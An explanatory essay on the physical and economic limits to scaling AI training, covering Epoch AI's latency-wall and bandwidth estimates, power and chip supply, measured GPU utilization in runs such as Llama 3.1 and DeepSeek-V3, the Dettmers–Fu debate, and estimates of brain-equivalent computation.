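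Expert parallelism, which works only for mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts on different chips and sends each token to the chip that holds its expert. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that a token visits one expert per layer and that all experts are equally busy. Both assumptions are generous. Many models send each token to several experts and then combine the results.

The table gives the total traffic per step when a method divides the work $X$ ways. $N$ is the number of parameters, $B$ the number of tokens in the batch and $L$ the number of layers. The data is $d_1$ numbers wide between layers and $d_2$ numbers wide inside them.

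| Method | What the chips exchange | Numbers moved per step |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients, once per step | $2N(X-1)$ |
| Tensor | Partial results, throughout each layer | about $8BL\sqrt{d_1 d_2 X}$ for large $X$ |
| Pipeline | Outputs, between stages | $2Bd_1(X-1)$ |
| Expert | Tokens' data, between layers | $2Bd_1(L-1)(X-1)/X$ |

Large training runs combine several kinds of parallelism. Falcon-180B, which has 180 billion parameters, trained on 4,096 chips with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism.

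Suppose a developer makes a cluster sixteen times larger but keeps the same model and batch. With data parallelism alone, total traffic would grow about sixteenfold. If the developer instead doubles both data and pipeline parallelism and quadruples tensor parallelism, total traffic only doubles. Each chip then has a sixteenth of its previous arithmetic and an eighth of its previous traffic. If bandwidth is the bottleneck, the cluster gets about eight times as much done with sixteen times the chips.

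This penalty is milder than the one Dettmers described, where doubling the number of chips can double the training time. Poorly arranged clusters may well slow down that way. But when bandwidth is the only limit and engineers divide the work well, adding chips still speeds up training, though each added chip helps less.

### Batch size, depth and latency

All of these methods leave each chip with smaller pieces of work. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs to multiply matrices of about 900 by 900 to stay busy, and with much smaller ones it waits for data from its own memory. Developers can keep the pieces large by enlarging the batch or widening the layers.

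The critical batch size limits how far a larger batch helps. A gradient computed from a few tokens is a noisy estimate of the best direction, and more tokens make it more precise. Once the estimate is good enough, further precision is worth little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018:

$$\text{progress per step} = \frac{\text{greatest possible progress}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

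The noise scale, $B_{\text{noise}}$, serves as the critical batch size. A batch of that size gives half the maximum progress per step, and a batch ten times larger gives 91 percent. The larger batch therefore needs 45 percent fewer steps but 5.5 times as much data.

The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because detecting the remaining errors takes more examples. From this reasoning and published data on how fast errors fall, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute (the FLOP in a run). A run with a million times more compute could then use a batch ten times larger.

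Layers have to run in order, so a deeper model takes longer per step however many chips it has. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how deep a model should be. They fitted a curve to the models from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study and found that the number of layers grew roughly as $N^{0.27}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model with a thousand times more parameters would have about 6.5 times as many layers. On their estimate it could also use a batch about ten times larger, which would roughly offset the extra depth. They admit the fit is weak evidence, because DeepMind did not test whether the depths it chose were the best.

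The last constraint is latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a single matrix multiplication on an A100, the chip before the H100, took at least about 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices were. Exchanging results also takes microseconds, and they estimated the total at 9 microseconds. By their estimate, one multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B took about a millisecond, so latency hardly affects present models. It starts to matter when a run needs so many steps that each one has to be very short.

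### The largest run that fits in three months

A simple calculation shows how the duration of a step limits the size of a run. Let $B$ be the number of tokens per step, $t$ the duration of the shortest possible step and $T$ the time available. Steps can't overlap, so the run gets through at most

$$D = \frac{BT}{t}$$

tokens. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP. According to the Chinchilla study, the best use of a given amount of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, so $D = 20N$. The largest run is then

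$$C = 6ND = 0.3D^2 = 0.3\left(\frac{BT}{t}\right)^2$$

With a batch of 60 million tokens and one-second steps, a training run could process 4.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens in three months (7.8 million seconds). That is enough data for a model with 23 trillion parameters, and the run would require about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A batch ten times larger would let the developer train a model ten times larger on ten times more data, which would use a hundred times more compute.

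This simplification treats batch size and step time as fixed, although a larger model can use a larger batch and usually has more layers. It also leaves out how each step could finish in one second. That would require about 8.5 million H100s running at their peak 16-bit rate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set out to determine whether the network could supply data to that many chips fast enough.

Start with latency alone. In their simplified network, each layer has two matrix multiplications. The forward pass has to do $2L$ of them in sequence and the backward pass another $2L$. If each takes at least a time $\tau$, the shortest step lasts $4L\tau$, and the limit becomes

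$$C_{\text{max}} = 0.3\left(\frac{BT}{4L\tau}\right)^2$$

If each multiplication takes 9 microseconds, a training step for a model with 100 layers takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. With batches of 4 million tokens, the largest run possible in three months is then about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, over about two billion steps. Buying more chips doesn't raise this limit, called the *latency wall*, because the multiplications must run one after another.

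A run at the wall would use its chips very inefficiently. To keep them busy with one layer per pipeline stage, the developer has to send at least $2L$ microbatches through the pipeline in each step, and each microbatch requires six multiplications, two forward and four backward. The shortest step is then $12L\tau$, three times as long as at the wall, so the largest run is a ninth as large, about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

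Bandwidth sets a stricter limit, since moving the data for one multiplication usually takes longer than 9 microseconds. Suppose a server can do $R$ multiply-and-add operations per second and receive $W$ numbers per second over the network. It holds a block of $d$ by $d$ parameters and works on $b$ tokens at a time. Each microbatch then takes $6d^2b$ operations, and tensor parallelism requires the server to receive $8db$ numbers. The arithmetic takes as long as the exchange when

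$$\frac{6d^2b}{R} = \frac{8db}{W}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d = \frac{4R}{3W}$$

For a server with eight H100s on an ordinary data-centre network, $d$ is about 26,400. The server must process about 591 tokens at a time to avoid being limited by memory bandwidth. A multiplication of that size takes about 100 microseconds, so the step takes about an eighth of a second.

| Conditions | Shortest step | Largest run in three months (FLOP) |
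|---|---|---|
| Chips stay busy, ordinary network | 125 milliseconds | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Chips stay busy, latency the only limit | 11 milliseconds | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips mostly idle, latency the only limit | 3.6 milliseconds | 2 × 10³¹ |

All three rows assume 4 million tokens per batch and 100 layers. At 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the formulas imply a cluster of about 2.4 million H100s. Because the formulas square the batch size, the number of layers and the step time, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn repeatedly that the results could be off by one or two orders of magnitude.

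Their full simulator lets the batch and the depth grow with the model and searches through the ways of dividing a run among chips. For each size of run, it looks for the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. They count scaling as efficient until utilization falls below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, reached that limit at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with V100 chips from 2017, 3 × 10²⁸ with A100s and 2 × 10²⁸ with H100s. The H100 does worse than the A100 because its arithmetic speed rose more than its bandwidth. Mixtures of experts on H100s reached the limit at 7 × 10²⁸.

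The simulator leaves out chip failures, uneven loads on experts and some of a model's smaller operations. Most of these omissions make the estimated limits too high. In a cluster of millions of chips, something is always broken, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers could manage that.

### What would move the limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated H100 clusters with better links. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between the chips in a server.

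| Change to the H100 cluster | End of efficient scaling for dense models (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink bandwidth between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Unlimited network bandwidth, latencies ten times shorter | 9 × 10³¹ |

More bandwidth alone raises the limit on efficient training runs by a factor of 20, and lower latency alone raises it by a factor of 5. Together they raise it by a factor of 2,500, because with only one improvement, the other constraint soon limits the run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anyone could cut latency by more than a factor of ten without a very different technology. They expect better interconnects to extend efficient scaling by a factor of 100 at most, which is less than the table implies. Part of that gain was already available in 2024, when NVIDIA offered a faster network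 between servers that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought would allow efficient runs of about 10³⁰ FLOP.

Batch size matters far more, and the uncertainty about it is much larger. DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2024 that the best batch size grows roughly as the cube root of training compute. A run a thousand times larger could then use a batch about ten times larger, compared with about three times on the baseline estimate. With DeepSeek's figure, efficient scaling on unchanged H100s ends at 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Another 2024 study, by Zhang and colleagues, found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data:

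$$B = 17.75 \times D^{0.47}$$

For 300 trillion tokens of data, the formula gives a batch of about 110 million tokens. When Epoch AI put the formula into the simulator, efficient scaling ended at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Small differences in the exponent have such large effects because a larger run allows a larger batch, which in turn allows a still larger run. Suppose the ratio of batch size to depth, $B/L$, grows as $C^\alpha$. The largest run is proportional to the square of that ratio, so

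$$C \propto K^{1/(1-2\alpha)}$$

where $K$ combines the hardware and the time available. If batch and depth grow equally fast, $\alpha$ is zero and the limit is simply $K$. DeepSeek's estimate gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.2, which raises $K$ to the power 1.67. If $\alpha$ ever reached 0.5, there would be no limit at all.

Efficient scaling on the same chips ends somewhere between 2 × 10²⁸ and 3 × 10³³ FLOP, depending on which published estimate of the critical batch size is used. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the top figure rather optimistic, partly because DeepSeek trained many of its models on more data for their size than the Chinchilla study recommends. But their baseline looks cautious. It assumes a batch of about 27 million tokens for a dense model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, while DeepSeek-V2 used about 40 million in a much smaller run. This comparison is inconclusive because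 DeepSeek-V2 is a mixture of experts, which may tolerate larger batches, and because a developer with spare chips can deliberately exceed the critical size.

Wider and shallower models would also raise the limit. Halving the number of layers would quadruple it if the model performed equally well. Epoch AI's researchers mention experiments in which others removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss in performance, but nobody had shown that developers could train models without those layers from the start.

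Developers could also raise the limit by training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. A run would then need fewer steps for the same FLOP, but it would produce a less capable model, so Epoch AI doesn't expect developers to do this. Many have done the opposite, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use afterwards. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the calculation above gives a limit about ten times lower. Methods that let chips communicate less often could raise the limit, if the resulting models are as good.

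### Power and chips may run short first

Three months before this work appeared, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* compared latency with three other possible limits. It estimated how much of each resource one developer could devote to a single run by 2030, assuming that runs would last two to nine months.

| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
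| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", a 2024 report from Epoch AI, concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP), a jump similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In its estimates, power would run short first and chips second.

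Such a run would need about 6 gigawatts. Llama 3.1 405B used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts for about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But the estimate assumes that chips will become four times more efficient, that 8-bit numbers will double that efficiency, and that runs will last three times as long. Power would therefore increase by a factor of about 200 rather than 5,000.

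The August study's range for latency is close to the latency wall of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but this agreement is weak evidence for either figure because the two calculations have little in common. In the August study, an exchange between servers takes longer as the cluster grows. With 300 million H100s, one multiplication takes about 50 microseconds including the exchange, and a layer needs eight of them, so each layer adds 400 microseconds to a step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation uses only 36 microseconds per layer. The August study offset much of its longer delay by assuming nine months of training and batches of 60 million tokens, a size that people had speculated GPT-4 used. For that case it arrived at 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

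A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is also ten times larger than the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which H100 clusters become inefficient in a three-month run. Most of the difference comes from the time allowed, because tripling the duration of a run makes the limit nine times larger. The three-month limit therefore corresponds to about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP over nine months.

Developers have a reason not to train for much longer than that. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a competitor who starts later with better ones can finish first. Suppose the amount a developer gets from each month of training grows at a rate $r$ with the starting date. For a model due on a fixed date, a run of length $T$ has to start $T$ earlier, and its value is proportional to

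$$T e^{-rT}$$

which is greatest when $T = 1/r$. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training three times more efficient each year and that hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35. Together that is a factor of about four a year, so $r$ is 1.4 and the best length is about 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times at the leading developers have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027. From then on, larger runs would have to come from more or faster chips.

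### How close the largest runs are

xAI's Grok 4 was the largest run Epoch AI had estimated as of September 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). If the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year from there, they would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in the second half of 2027.

Newer estimates point to a somewhat later date. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* and citing the New York Times, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations. The LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, based on what 200,000 H100s could do in three months with 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization. Neither estimate is based on a figure from the developer, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest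 known run. If GPT-6 Astra did take about 10²⁷ FLOP, the record only doubled in about a year. If training runs grew four- to fivefold a year from that level, one of 10²⁸ FLOP would come in the first half of 2028, and one of 2 × 10²⁸ later that year.

Data movement probably isn't the reason for the slower growth. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes how the large developers used much of their computing power to experiment with training methods before committing to long runs. Companies also need computing power to run the models they already sell.

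Hardware for a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP is on the way. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Three months at that rate would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. Longer runs add a further factor of 1.4 a year, for combined growth of 4.6 times a year, about the historical rate for training compute. Once runs stop getting longer, keeping up that pace will require faster construction, runs spread over several sites, or chips that do more computation using lower-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each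 quarter grows by only about 2.5 times a year.

The first threshold is therefore near enough to affect plans for the next few years, but the latency wall is not. Even if training compute grew fivefold a year, going from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would take about six years. Money would probably run out first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, and a run at the latency wall would need twenty times as much compute.

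### A limit on one run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did not estimate how large a training run general AI needs. Their limits apply to a single run in a fixed time, so the latency wall counts against general AI only if building it would take a larger run than the wall allows.

The limits also depend on the deadline. A developer willing to train for three years could do a run 144 times larger than in three months, if the batch size and model depth stayed the same. That would make little commercial sense, since the chips and methods would be out of date long before the end, but a government that cared only about the size of the run could do it.

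A cap on FLOP also does not fix what a run can achieve. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, then after four years a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would achieve as much as a run about 80 times larger using the original algorithms. Even among models from the same year, size and ability are only loosely related. According to Transformer, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller.

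## The case that present hardware is far from used up

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* within days, in an essay titled "Yes, AGI Can Happen – A Computational Perspective". Fu is an assistant professor at UC San Diego and leads Together AI's work on kernels, the programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU. He accepts that hardware has limits but thinks that AI systems are nowhere near them. As Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes the essay, leading training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak arithmetic rate, and inference (running a finished model) often uses less than 10 percent. Training with 4-bit numbers would bring a further gain. The models available when he wrote had also been trained on older hardware, because clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had barely come into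 use.

Fu's employer, Together AI, benefits if customers believe that GPUs can do much more than they do now. It rents out GPUs and makes them run faster, and in a press release Together AI (2026) reported 27 customer deals worth over $1 million and another worth over $1 billion. But Meta and DeepSeek have published enough about their training runs to check Fu's main number.

### Twenty percent of which peak

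An H100's peak rate doubles to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic rates but slower links within a server. The per-chip rates in the table below come from the developers' own reports, and the last two columns use the H100's peak rates.

| Model | Parameters | Chips | Numbers used | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
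|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 8,192 | 16-bit | 430 | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 16,384 | 16-bit | 400 | 41% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion per token) | 2,048 | mostly 8-bit | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | about 2 trillion (288 billion per token) | 32,000 | 8-bit | 390 | 39% | 20% |

Fu's 20 percent is right if measured against the chips' 8-bit peak. *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, an outside analysis by Baobao Algorithm Notes, gives about 37 percent for DeepSeek-V3, close to DeepSeek's own figure against the 16-bit peak. The two estimates therefore imply nearly the same chip speed. DeepSeek did its largest matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers but kept attention (the operation that relates each token to the others) and some smaller parts at higher precision, so a fair figure for its run is between 19 and 39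 percent.

The apparent headroom depends heavily on which peak is used. Well-written matrix multiplications reach 80 to 85 percent of an H100's peak in practice, so a run at 40 percent of peak could at most double its speed, while one at 20 percent could quadruple it.

The fifth column fits poorly with Fu's argument. Meta and DeepSeek moved to 8-bit numbers, which double a chip's peak speed, but their chips did no more useful arithmetic per second than those that trained Llama 3.1 with 16-bit numbers. The comparison isn't clean, because the two 8-bit models are mixtures of experts, which spend more time sending tokens between chips, and DeepSeek also had slower links. Still, a higher peak doesn't make training faster by itself.

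### Low utilization as evidence for both sides

When a chip does no useful arithmetic, it is sometimes waiting for data. Low utilization is therefore evidence of headroom, as Fu claims, and also of the bottleneck Dettmers describes.

A simple model helps to separate the two. Suppose each training step needs $A$ seconds of arithmetic at the peak rate and $M$ seconds of data movement. Utilization is $A/(A+M)$ if the two never overlap. If software schedules them to overlap perfectly, it rises to

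$$\frac{A}{\max(A, M)}$$

The gain is never more than a factor of two, and it shrinks as data movement takes up more of the step.

| Arithmetic (seconds) | Data movement (seconds) | Utilization without overlap | Utilization with perfect overlap | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 100% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 40% | 67% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 11% | 1.1 |

If data movement causes all of the idle time, the chips with the lowest utilization have the least to gain from better scheduling. They can be sped up only by moving less data or moving it faster. If the idle time has other causes, such as badly written kernels, low utilization means the hardware could do much more. The cause can't be determined from a utilization figure alone.

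The same model explains why 8-bit numbers may speed up training less than expected. In the run with 4 seconds of arithmetic and 6 of data movement, without overlap, doubling the arithmetic rate cuts the step from 10 seconds to 8, so training becomes 1.25 times faster. Utilization falls from 40 to 25 percent, but only because the peak has doubled. Smaller numbers help more if developers also use them to store and send data, because $M$ then falls as well.

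### What better software has recovered

NVIDIA's *Boosting MoE Training Throughput with Advanced Fusion Kernels* describes three causes of idle time that stood out when the company's engineers profiled a training step of a mixture-of-experts model.

One cause of idle time is the simple function that a network applies to the results of a matrix multiplication. The arithmetic is trivial, but an ordinary kernel writes the results to memory for another kernel to read back, and the core idles meanwhile. A second cause is converting numbers to a lower precision, which creates the same kind of delay and reduces the gain from using 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. The third is the ordinary processor (CPU) that directs the GPU. The number of tokens that go to each expert isn't known until the tokens arrive, and the GPU may have to wait while the CPU counts them.

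NVIDIA's engineers combined these steps into single kernels, which process the results while they are still in the core and don't need the CPU. The new kernels ran 1.3 to 2 times faster than separate ones. Overall training sped up by 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and by 93 percent for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model. The difference probably mostly reflects how well engineers had tuned each setup beforehand. These are a manufacturer's results for its own software, but the method is standard. It matters to the dispute because some of the waiting for data comes from unnecessary trips to memory, which software can remove without any improvement in bandwidth.

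Whole training runs have improved too. In 2024, ByteDance engineers reported that their MegaScale system had trained a 175-billion-parameter model at 55.2 percent utilization on 12,288 GPUs. That was 1.34 times the speed of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used training software, which implies that Megatron-LM reached about 41 percent. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, DeepSeek raised its utilization by about 60 percent between V2 and V3, although V3's use of 8-bit numbers must account for some of that.

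Utilization can differ even between companies that rent out the same chips. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, analyzed training on more than 2,000 H100s. One cloud provider's utilization was 10 percent below the average for a model the size of Llama 70B and 15 to 20 percent below for mixture-of-experts models.

The best single kernels use a far larger share of a chip's peak performance than whole training runs do. Together AI's *FlashAttention-3* describes an attention kernel that reaches up to 75 percent of an H100's peak. A training run can't reach that level just by using such kernels, because it also has to exchange data between chips and wait for the slowest one.

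Some losses are harder to recover. DeepSeek reported that each training step on 2,048 chips took about 20 seconds, including 2 seconds of pipeline idle time. More microbatches would shrink that share, but the critical batch size limits how far this can go. When exchanges between chips take longer than the arithmetic, no schedule can fully overlap the two. Training runs also lose time to broken hardware. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, though it kept the run going for more than 90 percent of the time.

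This suggests that better software could make the best current runs about 1.4 times faster, judging by the step from 40 to 55 percent that ByteDance achieved on older chips, and perhaps twice as fast if engineers removed nearly all the remaining inefficiency. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a doubling equals about half a year of growth. Better software also wouldn't raise the ceilings that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated, because their simulated clusters already lose little time to bad software. Better kernels would only bring real clusters closer to the simulated ones.

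### How utilization changes as clusters grow

Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B are a direct test of Dettmers's claim that doubling the number of GPUs can double the training time. Going from 8,192 to 16,384 chips cut utilization from 43 to 41 percent, so twice the chips did about 1.9 times the work. Meta attributed the drop to keeping the batch at 16 million tokens, which left each copy of the model with half as much data per step. Llama 4 Behemoth trained on 32,000 chips at about the same rate per chip as Llama 3.1 on half as many.

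*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez et al., 2024) reports a less favorable result from training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 2,048 H100s. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, each chip's throughput fell by about 37 percent, so sixteen times the chips did only about ten times the work. Each chip's power draw fell by only about 6 percent, which means the chips used almost as much electricity when idle as when doing useful work.

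The difference lies largely in how the engineers divided the work. Fernandez and colleagues used a form of data parallelism in which every chip stores only a slice of the model and must collect the other slices from all the other chips, layer by layer. Each collection takes longer as chips are added, until the chips finish their arithmetic and have to wait for data. They found that beyond a certain cluster size, it is more efficient to split the model's computation among chips as well, a method that engineers had considered inferior on smaller clusters. Meta already combined several methods of dividing the work.

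A well-divided job can keep nearly all its efficiency up to at least 32,000 chips, while a badly divided one loses efficiency within a couple of thousand. This is evidence against a maximum cluster size in the range developers have tried so far. It is little evidence about clusters of millions of chips, where the calculated limits begin, and developers rarely publish figures for setups that went badly.

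### Inference and the wrong yardstick

Peak arithmetic is a poor measure of how much faster a chip could run inference. A model writing text has to read its parameters from memory for every new token, and *Insights into DeepSeek V3*, a summary of a paper on that model's hardware, describes this stage as limited by memory bandwidth. Fu's figure of 5 percent of peak therefore doesn't show that inference has room for a twentyfold gain, which would be the largest reserve of all.

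An example from Fu's own company makes this concrete. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* describes a compiler in which AI agents rewrite and combine a model's kernels. On a B200, it got 2,118 tokens per second out of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, compared with 1,649 for kernels that engineers had written by hand. The model has about 1.24 billion parameters. If they take up two bytes each and the chip reads all of them for each token, as it does when it serves one user, then the chip's use of its two main resources is

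$$\frac{2 \times 1.24\times10^{9} \times 2{,}118}{2.25\times10^{15}} \approx 0.2\% \text{ of peak arithmetic}$$

$$\frac{2 \times 1.24\times10^{9} \times 2{,}118}{8\times10^{12}} \approx 66\% \text{ of memory bandwidth}$$

(The 2 in the upper line is two operations per parameter, and in the lower line it is two bytes per parameter.) The chip's arithmetic capacity would let it run more than 400 times faster, but the limit that actually constrains it leaves room for a speedup of only 1.5 times. The compiler's 28 percent gain is useful, and it was a large part of the gain available.

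A provider with many users can do much better by batching their requests. How much better depends on how many people send requests at once and how long they will wait. Storing each parameter in fewer bits also helps. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* measured up to 3.65 times more performance per dollar for the GLM-5 model on B200s with 4-bit parameters than on H200s with 8-bit ones. A B200 reads 1.7 times as many bytes per second as an H200, and each byte holds twice as many parameters, so it can read parameters 3.3 times as fast. Much of the measured gain could come from this faster reading rather than from the core spending less time idle.

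### Multiplying the gains

Fu's argument about clusters is right about timing. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* on LessWrong points out that NVIDIA's rack of 72 Blackwell chips came out in 2024, but companies only built gigawatt-scale systems with it in 2026. A model then takes months to train. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, forecasts about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the leading models of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028, about 15 times more.

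Gains from more chips, faster chips, lower precision and higher utilization multiply if they are independent. The table shows the combined gain over two of the runs above for a cluster of 100,000 B200s training with 4-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization.

| Change | Starting from DeepSeek-V3 | Starting from Llama 4 Behemoth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 49 | 3.1 |
| B200 instead of H800 or H100, both with 8-bit numbers | 2.3 | 2.3 |
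| 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers | 2 | 2 |
| Utilization of 40 instead of 20 percent | 2 | 2 |
| All together | about 440 | about 28 |

The factor of 440 depends more on the starting point than on anything else in the table. DeepSeek-V3 was a cheap run on a small cluster even for its time, and most of the increase comes from buying 98,000 more chips. Only the last two changes get more out of chips a developer already has, and older chips such as the H100 can't do 4-bit arithmetic.

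The factors also aren't independent. To reach 40 percent of its 4-bit peak, each B200 would have to sustain 3,600 trillion useful FLOP/s, about nine times what the chips in Meta's and DeepSeek's runs achieved. In standard eight-chip machines, the B200's network connection is no faster than theirs, so the developer would have to cut network traffic per operation to about a ninth or keep most of it on the fast links within a rack. The factor for newer chips is also less of a technical advance than it looks. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* found that the air-cooled B200 does only 14 percent more 16-bit arithmetic per area of silicon than its predecessor, and that most of its gain came from more silicon and lower-precision numbers.

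Whether 4-bit training works at the largest scale is still open. NVIDIA's researchers have trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in 4-bit numbers and could match the results of higher precision by switching to 16-bit near the end. That is encouraging, but a developer would take a considerable risk by trying it first on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Dylan Patel makes a bolder claim than Fu in *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He argues that designing models, kernels and chips together turns a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take between six and seven doublings, none of which could reduce the gain from another.

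Dettmers could accept much of this and still hold his position, because he thinks equal steps of progress need exponentially more resources. If the relation that Thompson and colleagues found for image recognition held for general AI, 28 times more computation would cut the error rate by about 31 percent, and 440 times more would roughly halve it. Nobody knows whether it does hold. But the headroom Fu describes settles the question only if general AI needs no more than about 30 times the computation of present training runs, and Fu needs a separate reason to think so.

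### What Dettmers and Fu agree on

Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in January 2026 on *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of The MAD Podcast. Both kept to their positions on hardware, with Dettmers stressing the movement of data and Fu stressing unused capacity.

Fu and Dettmers disagreed much less about what AI can already do. Fu said that AI agents had crossed a threshold even in writing GPU kernels, which he called the "final boss" of programming. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind. Both thought that the benefit depends on the user, who must break up the task, supply the context and know the field well enough to judge the result. The discussion of what to watch in 2026 covered small specialized models, a wider range of chips and alternatives to the transformer, none of which depends on ever larger GPU clusters.

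Some of the remaining disagreement between Fu and Dettmers is about definitions. Together AI's summary of Fu's essay uses the term "generally useful AI" and cites as support that current models already change complex work. Dettmers agrees that these models are useful, but he requires general AI to do physical work as well, so progress in writing kernels can't show that he is wrong.

Dettmers's and Fu's expectations about cost are a better test, because they concern the same quantity. In an interview with LinearB, a software company, Dettmers said that the cost of AI might spike as gains in computing efficiency reach a physical limit. If Fu is right, better kernels and number formats with fewer bits should keep lowering the cost of a given amount of training or generated text, even on chips that developers already own.

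## How much computation and communication human-level intelligence needs

Cheaper computation makes general AI feasible only if general AI doesn't need too much of it. To work out how much it needs, researchers usually estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match a human brain. Most of their estimates lie between 10¹² and Dettmers's 10²¹, and a few are higher. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so it could run a thousand minds if the lowest estimate is right, but a single mind would need a million H100s if Dettmers's is right.

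### How Dettmers arrived at 10²¹

In 2021, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on brain-like AI, published a criticism of Dettmers's estimate that breaks it down into its factors:

$$8.6\times10^{10} \times 200 \times (10{,}000\times 5) \times (5\times 50\times 5) = 1.075\times10^{21}$$

| Factor | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | Neurons in an adult brain |
| 200 | Time steps per second, each 5 milliseconds long |
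| 10,000 | Synapses per neuron (the contacts through which it receives signals) |
| 5 | Recent time steps that still matter at each synapse |
| 5 × 50 | Branches per neuron: 50 dendrites (the tree-like extensions that carry the synapses) with 5 branches each |
| 5 | Recent time steps that still matter in each branch |

Dettmers's formula includes the branches because dendrites do more than collect signals. A dendrite can produce its own electrical spike, which amplifies the signals in neighbouring branches and may cause the whole neuron to fire. Dettmers therefore compares a neuron to a small neural network, and his formula gives each neuron 62.5 million operations per time step.

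Byrnes thinks this estimate is far too high. The formula pairs every synapse with every branch, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A simulation could sum the signals within each branch and then sum the branches, which takes about 10,000 + 250 operations instead of 10,000 × 250. That change alone lowers the estimate by a factor of about 240.

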